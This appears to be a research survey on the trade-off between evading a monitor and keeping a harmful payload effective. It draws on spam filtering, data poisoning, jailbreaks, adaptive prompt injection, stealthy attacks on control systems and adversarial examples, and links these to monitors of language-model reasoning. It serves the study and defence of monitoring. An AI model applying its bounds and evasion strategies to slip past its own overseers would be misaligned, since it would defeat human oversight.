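# Does optimizing to evade a monitor weaken the behavior being hidden?

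## What evading a monitor means and how its cost is measured

Spam filtering is one of the oldest well-studied cases of an attacker who must satisfy two demands at once. A spammer has to get an advertisement past a filter and persuade people to buy something. If the filter blocks the message, the spammer can reword it until it passes, but each change that makes it look less like an advertisement may also make it less persuasive. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) included this limit in an early mathematical model of the problem. In the model, the spammer gains from every message that gets through, incurs a penalty for every change, and stops rewording before the message no longer helps to sell the product.

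A spam filter's statistics cover only delivery, so they can't show whether a reworded message still sells anything. Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008), in *Spamalytics*, tracked spam from sending to attempted purchase. They infiltrated a botnet (a network of hijacked computers that sends spam) and redirected the links in some of its pharmacy advertisements to a harmless copy of the shop. The botnet tried to send about 348 million of these messages, and mail servers accepted roughly a quarter. The copy received 10,522 visits and 28 attempted purchases. Filtering is only one stage between sending and sale, so a rewording that doubles the number of messages in inboxes but halves the share of readers who buy leaves total sales unchanged.

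Language models have since made rewording easy. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) cites evidence that rephrasing by these models substantially lowers detection by Gmail's spam filter, the open-source filter SpamAssassin and others. *SoK* (2025), a review of phishing mail written by language models, describes rewriting that changes the cues detectors use while keeping the sender's intent and the requested action. This suggests that evasion does little to weaken such mail, although a reworded message can make the same request less persuasively.

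### The terms

A *monitor* is any test, such as a filter or detector, that reads data, inputs, outputs or a model's reasoning and flags what looks harmful. The *payload* is the harmful effect the attacker wants, as opposed to whatever conceals it. For a spammer, the payload is sales. The *stealth cost* of getting an attack past the monitor is the share of the payload the attacker loses or the extra resources the attacker needs.

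An *adaptive attacker* knows the monitor and optimizes against it, but studies differ in how much the attacker knows. Dalvi and colleagues assumed the attacker knows everything about the filter. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called that assumption unrealistic and studied attackers who learn about a filter by sending it test messages. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), the adaptive attacker knows a defense's inputs and decision rules but not its numerical weights. The non-adaptive attacker in that paper knows nothing about the defense and uses one fixed attack.

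The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags. A monitor can catch every attack by flagging everything, so a detection rate means little without its false positive rate. Lowd and Meek's *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* compared filters at a false positive rate of 10%. It also briefly tested 5%, which made the filters easier to evade, because flagging less legitimate mail requires a more lenient threshold that also lets more spam through.

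Several fields that developed largely apart have faced the same problem. An *adversarial example* is an input changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. *Data poisoning* means adding or altering training data to change what a model learns. An attacker can use it to plant a *backdoor*, a behavior that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. *Steganography* hides a message (here, the payload) inside ordinary-looking content (the *cover*). Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can read this *chain of thought*. *Obfuscated reasoning* is a chain of thought that no longer shows a reader what the model is doing or why.

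### Maximizing harm under a limit on detection

All of these cases fit one statement. Let x stand for anything the attacker could do, E(x) for the payload effect it would have, and D(x) for the probability that the monitor flags it. The attacker's problem is then:

maximize E(x) subject to D(x) ≤ d

where d is the highest probability of detection the attacker will accept. Mathematicians call this constrained optimization. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, wrote data poisoning in this form: the attacker maximizes the errors of the trained model, subject to the added data points passing the filter. Dalvi and colleagues turned the problem around. Their spammer looks for the cheapest set of changes that gets a message past the filter, and makes those changes only if they cost less than the gain from getting through.

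Solving the problem for every value of d gives the *trade-off curve*, the greatest payload effect attainable at each limit d on the probability of detection. The curve never falls as d rises, since anything allowed under a strict limit is also allowed under a looser one. At d = 1 the monitor no longer matters. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) explored such a trade-off by giving damage weight α and detection risk weight 1 − α, then varying α between 0 and 1. With all the weight on damage, the poisoned points lay far from the clean data, and they moved in among the clean points as the weight shifted toward stealth. The earlier *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) measures a similar curve, showing how a spam filter's performance declines as the attacker is allowed to change more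 words per message. The best point on the curve for an attacker depends on the consequences of being caught, which matters for the design of monitors.

To see when evading a filter reduces sales, we can picture every possible message as a point on a flat map, where messages further east sell better. Messages differ from north to south in something buyers don't care about, such as the spelling of a suspicious word. Without a filter, the spammer picks a message on the eastern edge.

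A filter that flags everything north of some line leaves the spammer no worse off. If the spammer's favorite message is south of the line, the spammer can still send it. If it is north of the line, the spammer can move due south along the eastern edge to an equally good message that the filter doesn't flag. Early spam worked much like this. *"In vivo" spam filtering* describes disguised words that most people still recognize but that defeat simple word filters.

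If the line is turned so that the filter flags everything east of it, the spammer is much worse off, because every step toward safety reduces sales. The loss grows as the line moves west. Lowd and Meek give the example of the product's name: one would expect removing it to hurt the spammer more than removing most other words. A filter that could reliably recognize the offer itself, in any spelling, would be detecting what the payload needs. Most real filters have a line that slants somewhere between these two extremes.

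Koh and colleagues describe two filters for training data. One discards points that lie too far from the center of their class in any direction. The other, the "slab" filter, measures distance only along the line joining the centers of the two classes, on the theory that this is the direction that matters. Whether the slab filter hinders the attacker more depends on whether that theory is right. If another direction also affects the trained model, the attacker can move points along it without triggering the filter.

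### Three forms of stealth cost

The first form is a weaker effect. A simple formula measures it:

stealth cost = 1 − (best effect with the monitor) / (best effect without it)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best undisguised advertisement sells to 40 of every million people who read it, and the best version that can pass the filter sells to 30. The stealth cost is 1 − 30/40, or 25%. Suppose also that the filter lets through 5% of the undisguised messages and 90% of the disguised ones, and that people read every message that arrives. Sending a million undisguised messages then produces 2 sales, while sending a million disguised ones produces 27. Evasion can therefore be worthwhile even when the stealth cost is high. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues make the same point about poisoning, where stealthy attacks may be weaker but still do more damage in practice.

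*The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) applies this ratio to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. It compares the accuracy of the answers after a jailbreak with the accuracy of the original, unrestricted model. Using the same measure, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found an average loss of 33.1% in the weakest Claude model tested and 7.7% in the strongest. These figures are averages over many attacks, but the trade-off curve concerns the best attack, so they tend to overstate the stealth cost for a capable attacker. Even the best attack in a study gives only an upper bound on that cost, because somebody may find a better one.

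In the second form, the attacker needs more resources to get the same effect. In the poisoning attacks that Carnerero-Cano and colleagues studied, making poisoned points inconspicuous weakens each one, so the attacker adds more of them to compensate. In the *Good Word Attacks* experiments, a spammer with no access to the filter had to add up to 150 words to get half of the blocked spam through. A spammer who could send test messages needed 30, but had to do the testing first.

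Whether such a cost deters an attacker depends on their profit margin. Kanich and colleagues quote an estimated retail price of under $80 for sending a million messages. At $80, the 348 million pharmacy messages would cost about $28,000, or roughly $1,000 for each attempted purchase. If a filter doubled the number of messages needed per sale, a spammer paying that price could hardly afford to continue, but one who owned the botnet might be little affected.

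In the third form, the attacker has fewer effects to choose from. Lowd and Meek mention the credit card fraudster who avoids certain purchases because they would attract attention. The remaining purchases may go through at full value, so an experiment that measured only those would record no loss. This form is the easiest to miss because most experiments fix the payload in advance and measure only how well the attacker delivers it.

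### KL divergence and the best possible test

Each of these costs depends on the particular monitor, and a better monitor might raise them. There is a limit to how good a monitor can get, however, and it depends on how much harmful and harmless cases differ in whatever the monitor reads. *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures that difference. Take the probability of a case under the attacker's distribution p, divide it by the probability of the same case under the harmless distribution q, and take the logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of this number over cases that come from p. For two coins that land heads with probabilities p and q, *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives the formula:

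KL = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Suppose a gambler bets on heads at even odds with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, while a casino watches for unfair coins. The KL divergence between this coin and a fair one is 0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8, or about 0.020 per toss. It adds up over independent tosses, reaching about 2.0 after 100. A record of 60 heads in 100 tosses is therefore about 7.5 (e^2.0) times as probable with the loaded coin as with a fair one. For 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, the ratio exceeds 500 million. *Likelihood Theory in a Quantum World* (2019) states the general rule that, unless the divergence is zero, the likelihood that the other coin produced the record shrinks exponentially with the number of tosses.

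The best possible test flags the record when the ratio of these two likelihoods passes a threshold. No other test with the same false positive rate has a higher detection rate. For coins, this amounts to counting heads. A casino that flags 59 or more heads in 100 tosses will wrongly flag a fair coin about 4% of the time and catch the loaded one about 62% of the time. KL divergence also limits how well any test can do. The detection rate cannot exceed the false positive rate by more than the square root of half the total divergence, which is 32 percentage points after ten tosses. The best actual test on ten tosses falls well short of that limit. It flags eight or more heads and catches 17% of loaded coins at a false positive rate of 5%.

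If the gambler switches to a coin that lands heads 55% of the time, the average winnings per toss fall by half, but the KL divergence falls to a quarter of its previous value, about 0.005. The casino's 100-toss test then catches the gambler only 24% of the time, and the casino needs about 400 tosses to raise that back to 60%. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) uses KL divergence to prove that, in general, the number of tosses needed grows as one over the square of the difference between the coins. A theorem on stealthy attacks in control systems also uses KL divergence to bound the harm they can do.

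Shlens (2014) lists further properties of the measure in *Notes on Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Likelihood Theory*: it is zero when the two distributions match exactly, it changes when p and q are swapped, and it can be infinite. It is infinite when the attacker sometimes produces something that harmless sources never do, like a seven on an ordinary die, so seeing it once is enough to identify the attacker.

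The relevant divergence is in the data the monitor reads. If the gambler tosses a fair coin and steals chips from the table instead, the divergence in the record of tosses is zero, and no analysis of that record will find the theft. A low divergence therefore guarantees that the monitor will do poorly. The monitor may also do poorly when the divergence is high, because a real monitor rarely has access to either distribution and may fall far short of the best test.

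### Two errors in reading studies of evasion

Many published detection rates come from tests on attackers who ignored the monitor. Such tests reveal little about the trade-off curve, since an attacker who never tried to satisfy the constraint will often violate it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-examined 12 defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions that an outsider slips into the material a model reads). Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but most of the defenses failed more than 90% of the time against adaptive attackers. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) likewise found that defenses which looked strongest against fixed attacks failed up to 50% of the time against adaptive ones. In data poisoning, Koh and colleagues found that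 none of the existing attacks they tried got past the filters, while attacks built to do so succeeded, and they warned of a false sense of security. These results do not show that evasion took little effort, though. Nasr and colleagues assumed large computing budgets and deliberately did not assess how hard each defense was to break, so their study leaves the second form of stealth cost unmeasured.

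The opposite error is to count every evasion as a success without checking that the payload still works, which makes a monitor look worse than it is. Nikolić and colleagues avoided this by making models refuse harmless mathematics and biology questions with known answers, so that they could grade the answers jailbreaks produced. Attacks that were about equally good at getting an answer differed enormously in how often the answer was right. Some reduced accuracy by almost nothing, and the worst reduced it by 92%.

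Checking the payload can also confirm that a threat is real. *The Fragility of Trigger-Tag Mechanisms for Misuse Detection in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) notes that detection rates do not show whether an evasion preserved a phishing message or destroyed it. It measured this and found that the evading messages generally stayed fluent and close in meaning to the originals. Similarity in meaning is still a proxy for the payload, which in phishing is the number of people who fall for the message.

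## How much harm fits under a fixed limit on detectability

An experiment can only show what the best attack so far achieves against the best monitor so far. Control engineers have proved a limit that holds for every attack of a certain kind and every possible monitor. They study machinery that a computer runs from a distance, such as pumps, generators and vehicles. Sensors send readings to the computer, and the computer sends commands back.

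*Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* (Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta, 2017) considers an attacker who controls the channel that carries an operator's commands to a machine. The attacker can replace any command with any other, and knows how the machine responds, how noisy it is and which command the operator sent. The operator sees only the sensor readings, but can run any test on them.

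One example is a water tank with a pump and a level gauge, where the operator's software predicts each gauge reading from earlier readings and the commands it has sent. The predictions are never exact, because the water flow and the gauge both fluctuate at random. The theorem assumes that these fluctuations are independent from one moment to the next and follow a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve). In normal operation, the prediction errors are then also independent and Gaussian, and the operator knows how large they usually are.

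When the attacker changes the commands, the software still predicts from the original ones, so its errors change. They may depart from their usual bell curve, for instance by growing larger, or they may become predictable from earlier errors. Bai and colleagues show that the KL divergence between attacked and normal readings is the sum of these two effects. They measure harm by the increase in the average squared prediction error, relative to its normal size for each sensor. An added error of 1 on a single gauge means that the attack has doubled that gauge's average squared error.

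### The bound

Bai and colleagues hold the detection rate above a fixed level and ask how fast the false positive rate can fall as readings accumulate. An attack is *epsilon-stealthy* if, in the long run, no test can make the false positive rate fall faster than e^(−εk), where k is the number of time steps. For attacks whose long-run averages converge, this is the same as limiting the KL divergence to ε per step. The gambler with the 60% coin had an ε of about 0.02 per toss.

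Such a limit delays detection without preventing it. If an attacker on a one-sensor machine uses the full allowance at ε = 0.01, the best test has a roughly even chance of catching the attack within 1,400 readings, at a false positive rate below one in a million. Collecting 1,400 readings takes 14 seconds at 100 readings a second and eight weeks at one reading an hour.

The theorem gives the most harm that any epsilon-stealthy attacker can do:

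added error ≤ N (d(ε/N) − 1)

Here N is the number of sensor outputs, and d(x) is the solution, no smaller than 1, of

d(x) = 2x + 1 + log d(x)

with the natural logarithm. (This d is a function, unrelated to the detection limit d in the previous section.) It is the factor by which the average squared prediction error can grow when the attacker may spend a divergence of x per sensor.

If ordinary errors are Gaussian with variance 1 and attacked errors are Gaussian with variance d, the KL divergence between them is (d − 1 − log d)/2. Setting this equal to x and rearranging gives the equation for d(x). The rest of the proof shows that no other pattern of errors works better, because independent Gaussian errors are the hardest to tell from ordinary ones among all patterns with the same average square. The best attack therefore imitates the machine's existing noise, with a slightly larger variance.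 The attacker needs to know only how the machine works and what the intended command is. Seeing the machine's internal state as well would not allow any more harm.

The solution is about 1.21 for x = 0.01 and about 1.77 for x = 0.1. The first can be checked by substitution, since 0.02 + 1 + log 1.21 is about 1.21. The table lists other values.

| Divergence per sensor, x | d(x) | Added error per sensor | 2√x |
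|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 1.21 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 1.77 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 24.2 | 23.2 | 6.3 |

The last column approximates the added error when x is small. If we write d as 1 + u, then log(1 + u) is close to u − u²/2 for small u, and the equation becomes 1 + u = 2x + 1 + u − u²/2. Most terms cancel, leaving u² = 4x, or u = 2√x. The same square-root relationship held in the gambler example, where halving the winnings cut the divergence to a quarter.

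A small tolerance therefore allows disproportionate harm. Raising x from 0 to 0.01 lets the attacker add 0.21 units of error, while raising it from 1 to 1.01 allows only about 0.026 more. Tightening the limit a hundredfold, from 0.01 to 0.0001, reduces the harm only about tenfold. For large x, the logarithm matters little, and each further unit of divergence adds about 2 units of error.

An attacker who wants to stay hidden indefinitely has to keep the total divergence within a fixed limit. If that limit is 1, the attacker can add an error of 0.21 to each of 100 readings from one sensor, for a total error of 21. Over 10,000 readings, the attacker can add only 0.02 to each, for a total of about 200. Operating for a hundred times as long yields only about ten times the harm, because harm grows with the square root of the number of readings, as the length of a hidden message does in steganography.

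Extra sensors help the operator. At ε = 0.1, an attacker can add up to 0.77 to the squared error of a single sensor. With ten sensors and the same ε, the average added error per sensor is at most 0.21. These are upper limits, and the attacker may not reach them. Bai and colleagues prove that an attack can reach the bound when suitable commands could produce any desired pattern of readings, which requires at least as many command channels as sensors. In a simulated machine with three sensors and two command channels, their attack came fairly close to the bound but did not reach it.

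### Damage that no sensor shows

At ε = 0 the function d equals 1 and the added error is zero, so a perfectly stealthy attacker does no harm by the theorem's definition. This is limited reassurance, because the theorem measures harm by the errors in predicting the readings, and perfect stealth means that the readings have exactly the distribution they would have without an attack. On the map of spam messages, the monitor's line faces due east, and every gain in harm brings the attacker closer to it.

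If two water tanks stand on one scale, the scale shows only their combined weight. An attacker can pump water from one tank to the other without changing the reading until one runs dry or the other overflows.

*Zero dynamics* are motions that an input can sustain inside a machine without changing any sensor reading. Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, proved that an attack on a noiseless linear machine (one where the effects of separate inputs add up) is undetectable if and only if it excites only zero dynamics. In one of their examples, a small power grid has three generators and the monitor measures only the first. An attack on the electrical load drives the second and third generators out of control, while the first runs exactly as normal.

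Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, sending the machine test signals that the attacker doesn't know about won't expose such an attack. Effects add up in a linear machine, so the response to the test signal looks the same in the readings with or without the attack. Adding noise doesn't remove these attacks either, for the same reason.

So the theorem of Bai and colleagues doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the machine has no *invariant zeros*, not because of noise. Invariant zeros are the mathematical condition under which zero dynamics exist. Without that assumption, the prediction errors could stay at their normal level while a tank emptied.

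The damage from a hidden disturbance depends on whether it grows or fades. Its size changes by a constant factor at each step. If the factor is below 1, the disturbance fades and the attacker gains little, but at 1.1 it is more than a hundred times larger after 50 steps. Teixeira, Shames and colleagues (2012), in *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries*, tested the growing kind on a laboratory rig with four connected water tanks. The attack began after about 30 seconds, and one tank was empty at about 55 seconds. The alarm went off only afterwards, when a pump had reached its limit and the rig no longer behaved as the attacker had assumed. Teixeira and colleagues note that oversized pumps make this worse because they let the attack run longer before reaching a limit.

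The same paper gives a test for whether harm is limited when an attacker slowly introduces a constant error into commands or readings while keeping the alarm signal below its threshold. The harm is limited if and only if every such error that leaves the alarm signal unchanged also leaves the machine unchanged. If even one harmful error leaves the alarm signal unchanged, the attacker can increase it as far as the equipment allows. Otherwise, the greatest possible harm is proportional to the alarm threshold. *The Vulnerability of Cyber-Physical System under Stealthy Attacks* (2020) gives a corresponding condition for attacks that vary over time. Their harm is unlimited only if the machine has a hidden motion that grows and that the attacker can produce.

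The choice of sensors can decide which case applies, making the worst case much worse or much better even if the statistical test stays the same. *Stealthy Cyber-Attacks on Vehicle Lateral Dynamics* (2026) analyzes this for a car's steering. If the monitor measures how fast the car is turning, the hidden sideways motion always dies out. If it measures sideways acceleration instead, the motion dies out only if the car's properties meet a further condition.

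Pasqualetti and colleagues give an example of how much one trusted measurement can help a monitor. In a standard model of a power grid with 14 junctions, an attacker can fool a monitor that checks each moment separately by falsifying as few as four measurements. A monitor that also uses the grid's behavior over time and has one trusted generator measurement detects any falsification of the others, however many the attacker controls.

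Both attacks and defenses have improved recently. A zero-dynamics attack originally required an exact model of the machine. *Online Detection and Mitigation of Robust Zero Dynamics Anomaly Behavior* (2025) describes a version that needs only an approximate model and still has a negligible effect on the readings. *Zero Dynamics Attack Detection and Isolation in Cyber-Physical Systems with Event-triggered Communication* (2025) describes a defense that connects auxiliary systems to the machine so that previously hidden motions affect the monitor's readings. It works even if the attacker knows how the auxiliary systems behave and can tamper with every communication channel. The result on test signals does not apply to this defense, because it changes what the monitor can observe.

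### Attackers who falsify the readings

An attacker who changes sensor data instead of commands can do harm with perfect stealth even when the machine has no zero dynamics. *An Optimal Linear Attack Strategy on Remote State Estimation* (Liu, Ni and colleagues, 2020) studies a sensor that sends its prediction errors to a distant computer, which uses them to estimate the machine's true state. In the simplest case, with one sensor and one quantity to estimate, the attacker reverses the sign of every error. The errors follow a bell curve centered on zero, so reversing their signs leaves their distribution unchanged, and no test on the data can detect the attack. But every correction the computer makes now moves its estimate in the wrong direction.

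Using Liu and colleagues' formula, we can calculate the damage when the machine and its sensor both have noise with variance 1. If 80% of any deviation in the machine persists from one step to the next, the average squared error of the estimate rises about fivefold. If 95% persists, the error rises more than twentyfold. The damage is finite because they assumed a stable machine, in which deviations eventually fade.

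Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic (2022), in *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems*, removed that protection. They studied machines that use cameras and neural networks as well as ordinary sensors, and let the attacker control both the images and the sensor readings. They also used a stricter definition of stealth, under which no test's detection rate may exceed its false positive rate by more than ε. For ε = 0.1, their proof requires a total divergence of no more than about 0.01, however long the attack lasts. Under Bai and colleagues' definition of epsilon-stealthy, with ε = 0.01, an attacker can reach that total in a single step.

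Even under this definition, some machines permit attacks that are almost perfectly stealthy and push the machine as far from its proper state as the attacker likes. For example, if a controller is balancing a pendulum upright, an attacker can send it images and readings of an imaginary pendulum that stays up while the real one falls. The attacker hardly needs to push the real pendulum, because gravity pulls it down.

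Khazraei and colleagues prove that this is possible under three main conditions. The machine must be unstable when nobody controls it, the controller must quickly return it to its proper state in normal operation, and the attacker must have an accurate estimate of the machine's true state. The attacker doesn't need that estimate if the machine is linear. If the controller uses a network to extract the state from images, near-perfect stealth requires that network to make only small errors.

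Surprisingly, the condition on the controller means that better control can make an attack harder to detect. The imaginary pendulum starts slightly out of line with the real one, and this mismatch is the main evidence of an attack. A good controller quickly corrects the mismatch, after which the imaginary pendulum behaves like a normal one. A poor perception network weakens the guarantee that an attack will go undetected, but it also makes the machine work worse when nobody is attacking it.

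In a simulation of the pendulum, a controller trained by reinforcement learning worked from camera images and a measurement of angular velocity. The attacks drove the pendulum into the unsafe region, and when the estimate of the true state was accurate enough, the alarm signal stayed at the same level as without an attack. The simulation used one standard detector, so the claim about every possible detector rests on the proof. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a machine that fails them may still be vulnerable. However, the attacker has to rewrite the images before they reach the controller, which is much harder than placing a misleading sticker on a road sign.

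*Vulnerability Analysis of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy False Data Injection Attacks* (2023) applies the same strict definition of stealth to other nonlinear machines. In all of this work, harm is how far the machine's true state is from where it should be, and the monitor has no independent measurement of that state. This explains why the harm can be unlimited even though Bai and colleagues found no harm.

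### From machines to learned systems

The square-root relationship holds whenever a small shift in behavior adds harm in proportion to its size and divergence in proportion to its square, so it isn't limited to water tanks or bell curves. This is typical when the behavior can change smoothly, as when a language model slightly raises the frequency of an action it would sometimes take anyway. If the model does something a harmless model never does, a single observation is enough to detect it, as with the die that lands on seven.

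*Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel* (2021) extends the trade-off to Markov decision processes, the mathematical setting of reinforcement learning, where a system makes a series of decisions. The exact problem is hard to solve, so the paper replaces detectability with an upper bound on it. It finds that the best attack under this bound follows a fixed but randomized policy.

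The exact numbers are much harder to transfer to monitors that read reasoning or code. Bai and colleagues could compare an attack with the known distribution of normal readings, but nobody can specify the probability of every harmless piece of reasoning or code. Without those probabilities, an operator can't run the best possible test, which their bound assumes, so an attacker could do more harm than the bound suggests at the same observed detection rate.

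The function d(x) also relies on Gaussian noise, for which the hardest disguise to detect is more Gaussian noise. With a different kind of noise, both the best disguise and the amount of harm it permits may change. Even in control engineering, KL divergence is used partly for convenience. *Path Integral Methods for Synthesizing and Preventing Stealthy Attacks* (2025) uses it for nonlinear systems because the error rates of the best test are generally difficult to calculate, and warns that it may be a poor measure of stealth over a limited time. The theorem describes long-run behavior, so this limitation matters for AI systems that complete a task in a few hundred steps.

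The remaining difficulty is agreeing on a measure of harm. Even in the original theorem, the choice of measure affects how strict a limit looks. At x = 0.01 the squared error rises by only 21%, but the attacker's injected disturbance is typically 46% as large as the normal prediction error, because 0.46² is about 0.21. *Stealthy bias injection attack detection based on Kullback-Leibler divergence* (2026) considers only attacks whose effect reaches a chosen minimum, and measures how detectable they are. This approach is useful to defenders, but someone must first define the effect.

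Engineers can agree on a safe range of levels for a water tank, but there is no such common scale for the harm a language model might do. Much of that harm would not show up as an average error over many outputs. For example, a program with one planted security flaw can handle every ordinary input correctly, and so have an average error of zero, until someone exploits the flaw.

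## Adversarial examples: fooling a classifier and a detector at once

Researchers who attack image classifiers, which are programs that sort pictures into categories, can define harm more easily. The attack succeeds if the classifier gives a wrong answer and fails otherwise, so when evading a detector makes the attack harder, the attacker usually has to change the image more. Attackers care about the size of the change because a person may also look at the picture.

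### How the search works

To find an adversarial example, an attacker starts with an ordinary image x and looks for the image x′ that minimizes

(distance between x and x′)² + c × (penalty for failing to fool the classifier)

One common measure of distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, turning four black pixels white is a distance of 2, and so is changing 400 pixels by 0.1 each. The classifier gives every category a score, and the penalty is the gap between the highest score and the score of the category the attacker wants, so it is zero once that category has the highest score. The number c sets how much the penalty counts relative to the distance. If c is too small, the image barely changes and the classifier still gets it right, but if c is too large, the image changes more than it needs to.

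A detector adds a second penalty, which is positive while the detector flags the image and zero once the image passes. Any image that fools both the classifier and the detector also fools the classifier, so the nearest image that fools both is at least as far from the original as the nearest one that fools the classifier. How much farther depends on what the detector measures. An image has hundreds or thousands of pixel values, so an attacker can alter it in many ways. If the detector measures something unrelated to the wrong answer, there will usually be a nearby image that fools both.

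### Ten detectors and three kinds of attacker

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, used this kind of search on ten detectors from seven papers. They considered three attackers: one who doesn't know there is a detector, one who knows how the defender trained it but not its exact weights, and one who knows everything about it.

Two of the defenses trained a neural network to recognize adversarial examples. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they caught about 98% of the examples from attackers who didn't know about the defenses. Attackers with full knowledge of the defenses evaded them every time, and the average distance rose only from 2.05 to 2.26 for one defense and 2.31 for the other. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs, the increase was under 5%.

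An attacker with partial knowledge can train a similar model and attack that, hoping the result also works on the real one. On digits, this required an average distance from the original image of 5.1 without a detector and 5.3 with one. Not knowing the exact model increased the required distance much more than the detector did.

Other detectors cost a fully informed attacker more:

| Detector | Images | Distance without it | Distance with it | Ratio |
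|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" category | Digits | 2.05 | 2.26 | 1.10 |
| Separate detector network | Digits | 2.05 | 2.31 | 1.13 |
| Network reading the classifier's inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 | 1.34 |
| Comparison with typical training images | Digits | 2.05 | 3.81 | 1.86 |
| Randomized dropout | Digits | 2.05 | 3.68 | 1.80 |
| Randomized dropout | CIFAR-10 | about 0.2 | 1.1 | about 5 |

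Randomized dropout runs an image through the classifier many times (30 in these tests), switching off a different random part of the network each time, and flags the image if the answers vary too much. An ordinary photograph of a cat looks like a cat to almost every version of the network. The nearest adversarial example lies just across the boundary between two categories, and that boundary moves a little from one version to the next, so the answers vary. To avoid being flagged, an adversarial example has to lie deep enough inside the wrong category for nearly all versions to agree.

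This explains why evading dropout required such a large change. The learned detectors relied on traces that attacks happened to leave, and an attacker could remove those with little extra change. Dropout detects when the classifier was only narrowly fooled, as usually happens when the change is small. The attacker's two aims, a small change and a steady wrong answer, therefore conflict. Carlini and Wagner point out that fooling every random version of the network is about as hard as fooling a network the attacker has never seen, which on CIFAR-10 takes a change roughly four times as large.

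Even a fivefold increase in the size of the change may not matter to the attacker. On CIFAR-10, the original change was so small that people still couldn't see it after the increase. On digits, the increase was proportionally much smaller, but the changes were almost large enough for people to notice.

These increases are only upper bounds on what evasion requires, as is true of any such measurement. In the first attack on the dropout detector, the detector still caught 60% of the examples. Carlini and Wagner traced the failure to a penalty that their search method handled poorly, and an attack with a better penalty succeeded 98% of the time.

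The choice of test images can also make a detector seem more effective than it is. One detector worked on handwritten digits because their borders are almost always black and typical attacks changed them slightly. It found no such difference on CIFAR-10. The detector that compared images with typical training images was the hardest to evade on digits but failed completely on CIFAR-10, where it rated 80% of adversarial examples as more typical than the originals.

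### Detection can at most double the distance

These experiments don't rule out a future detector that forces attackers to make very large changes. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) proves a limit on how much any detector can help.

The theorem compares a classifier, which must label every image, with a detector, which here means a classifier that may reject an image instead of labeling it. A classifier is robust on an image x at distance r if it correctly labels every image within r of x. A detector is robust on x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every other image within ε of x.

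Tramèr shows how to turn a detector robust at distance ε into a classifier robust at ε/2. The classifier runs the detector on the input image and uses the detector's label if there is one. If the detector rejects the image, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 for one that the detector accepts, and uses the label the detector gives that image.

Suppose an attacker has changed an image x by at most ε/2. If the detector labels the altered image, the label is correct, because the altered image is within ε of x. If the detector rejects it, the search will find an accepted image within ε/2 of the altered one, because x is such an image. The image it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so its label is also correct.

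The converse also holds. Given a classifier robust at ε/2, we can build a detector that accepts an image only if the classifier gives the same label to everything within ε/2 of it. The original image x passes this test. If an attacker moves x by up to ε, the point halfway between x and the altered image is within ε/2 of both. The classifier labels the halfway point correctly because it is robust at ε/2. If the detector accepts the altered image, the classifier must give that image the same, correct label.

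Allowing a classifier to reject suspicious images can therefore at most double the distance an attacker needs. Let r be the greatest distance at which any classifier could be robust on, say, 80% of images. If a detector were robust on 80% of images at more than 2r, the first construction would turn it into a classifier robust on 80% of images at more than r, which contradicts the definition of r. By the second construction, some detector achieves the full doubling.

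The fivefold increase from dropout doesn't contradict this limit, because the limit is relative to the best possible classifier and Carlini and Wagner attacked an ordinary one. Half of 1.1 is 0.55, and by 2022 a classifier stayed correct on 66% of CIFAR-10 images at the larger distance of 0.85, according to figures in Tramèr's paper. Dropout gave a weak classifier some of the protection that a better classifier has without any detector.

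The theorem's main weakness is that it ignores computing time. No computer could search every image within ε/2 when the detector is a neural network, so the "best possible classifier" may be one that nobody can run. A practical detector could then be robust at more than twice the distance that practical classifiers achieve. Tramèr doubts that extra computing would help much, since the evidence suggests that a shortage of training data limits robust classifiers, and the construction needs no additional data. But this argument rests on current experience, and the theorem doesn't prove it.

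The result is still useful for checking published claims. One CIFAR-10 detector was reported to be robust on 75% of images at a distance of 2.9. That would imply a classifier, however slow, that is robust on 75% of images at 1.45, while the best known classifier was robust on only 30%. Of the 14 published detectors that Tramèr examined, 12 implied classifiers far better than any known. One paper reported robustness on handwritten digits at a distance greater than the average gap between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. At that distance, an attacker could replace a 3 with an 8. Most of the papers had tested their detectors only on fixed attacks.

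A few defenses come with a mathematical proof that they work on a given share of images, so nobody can overstate their results. The results of the best ones agree closely with the theorem. One classifier was proven robust on 39% of CIFAR-10 images when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 4/255 of the brightness range, and one detector was proven robust on 37% at 8/255. At twice those limits, the figures were 33% and 32%.

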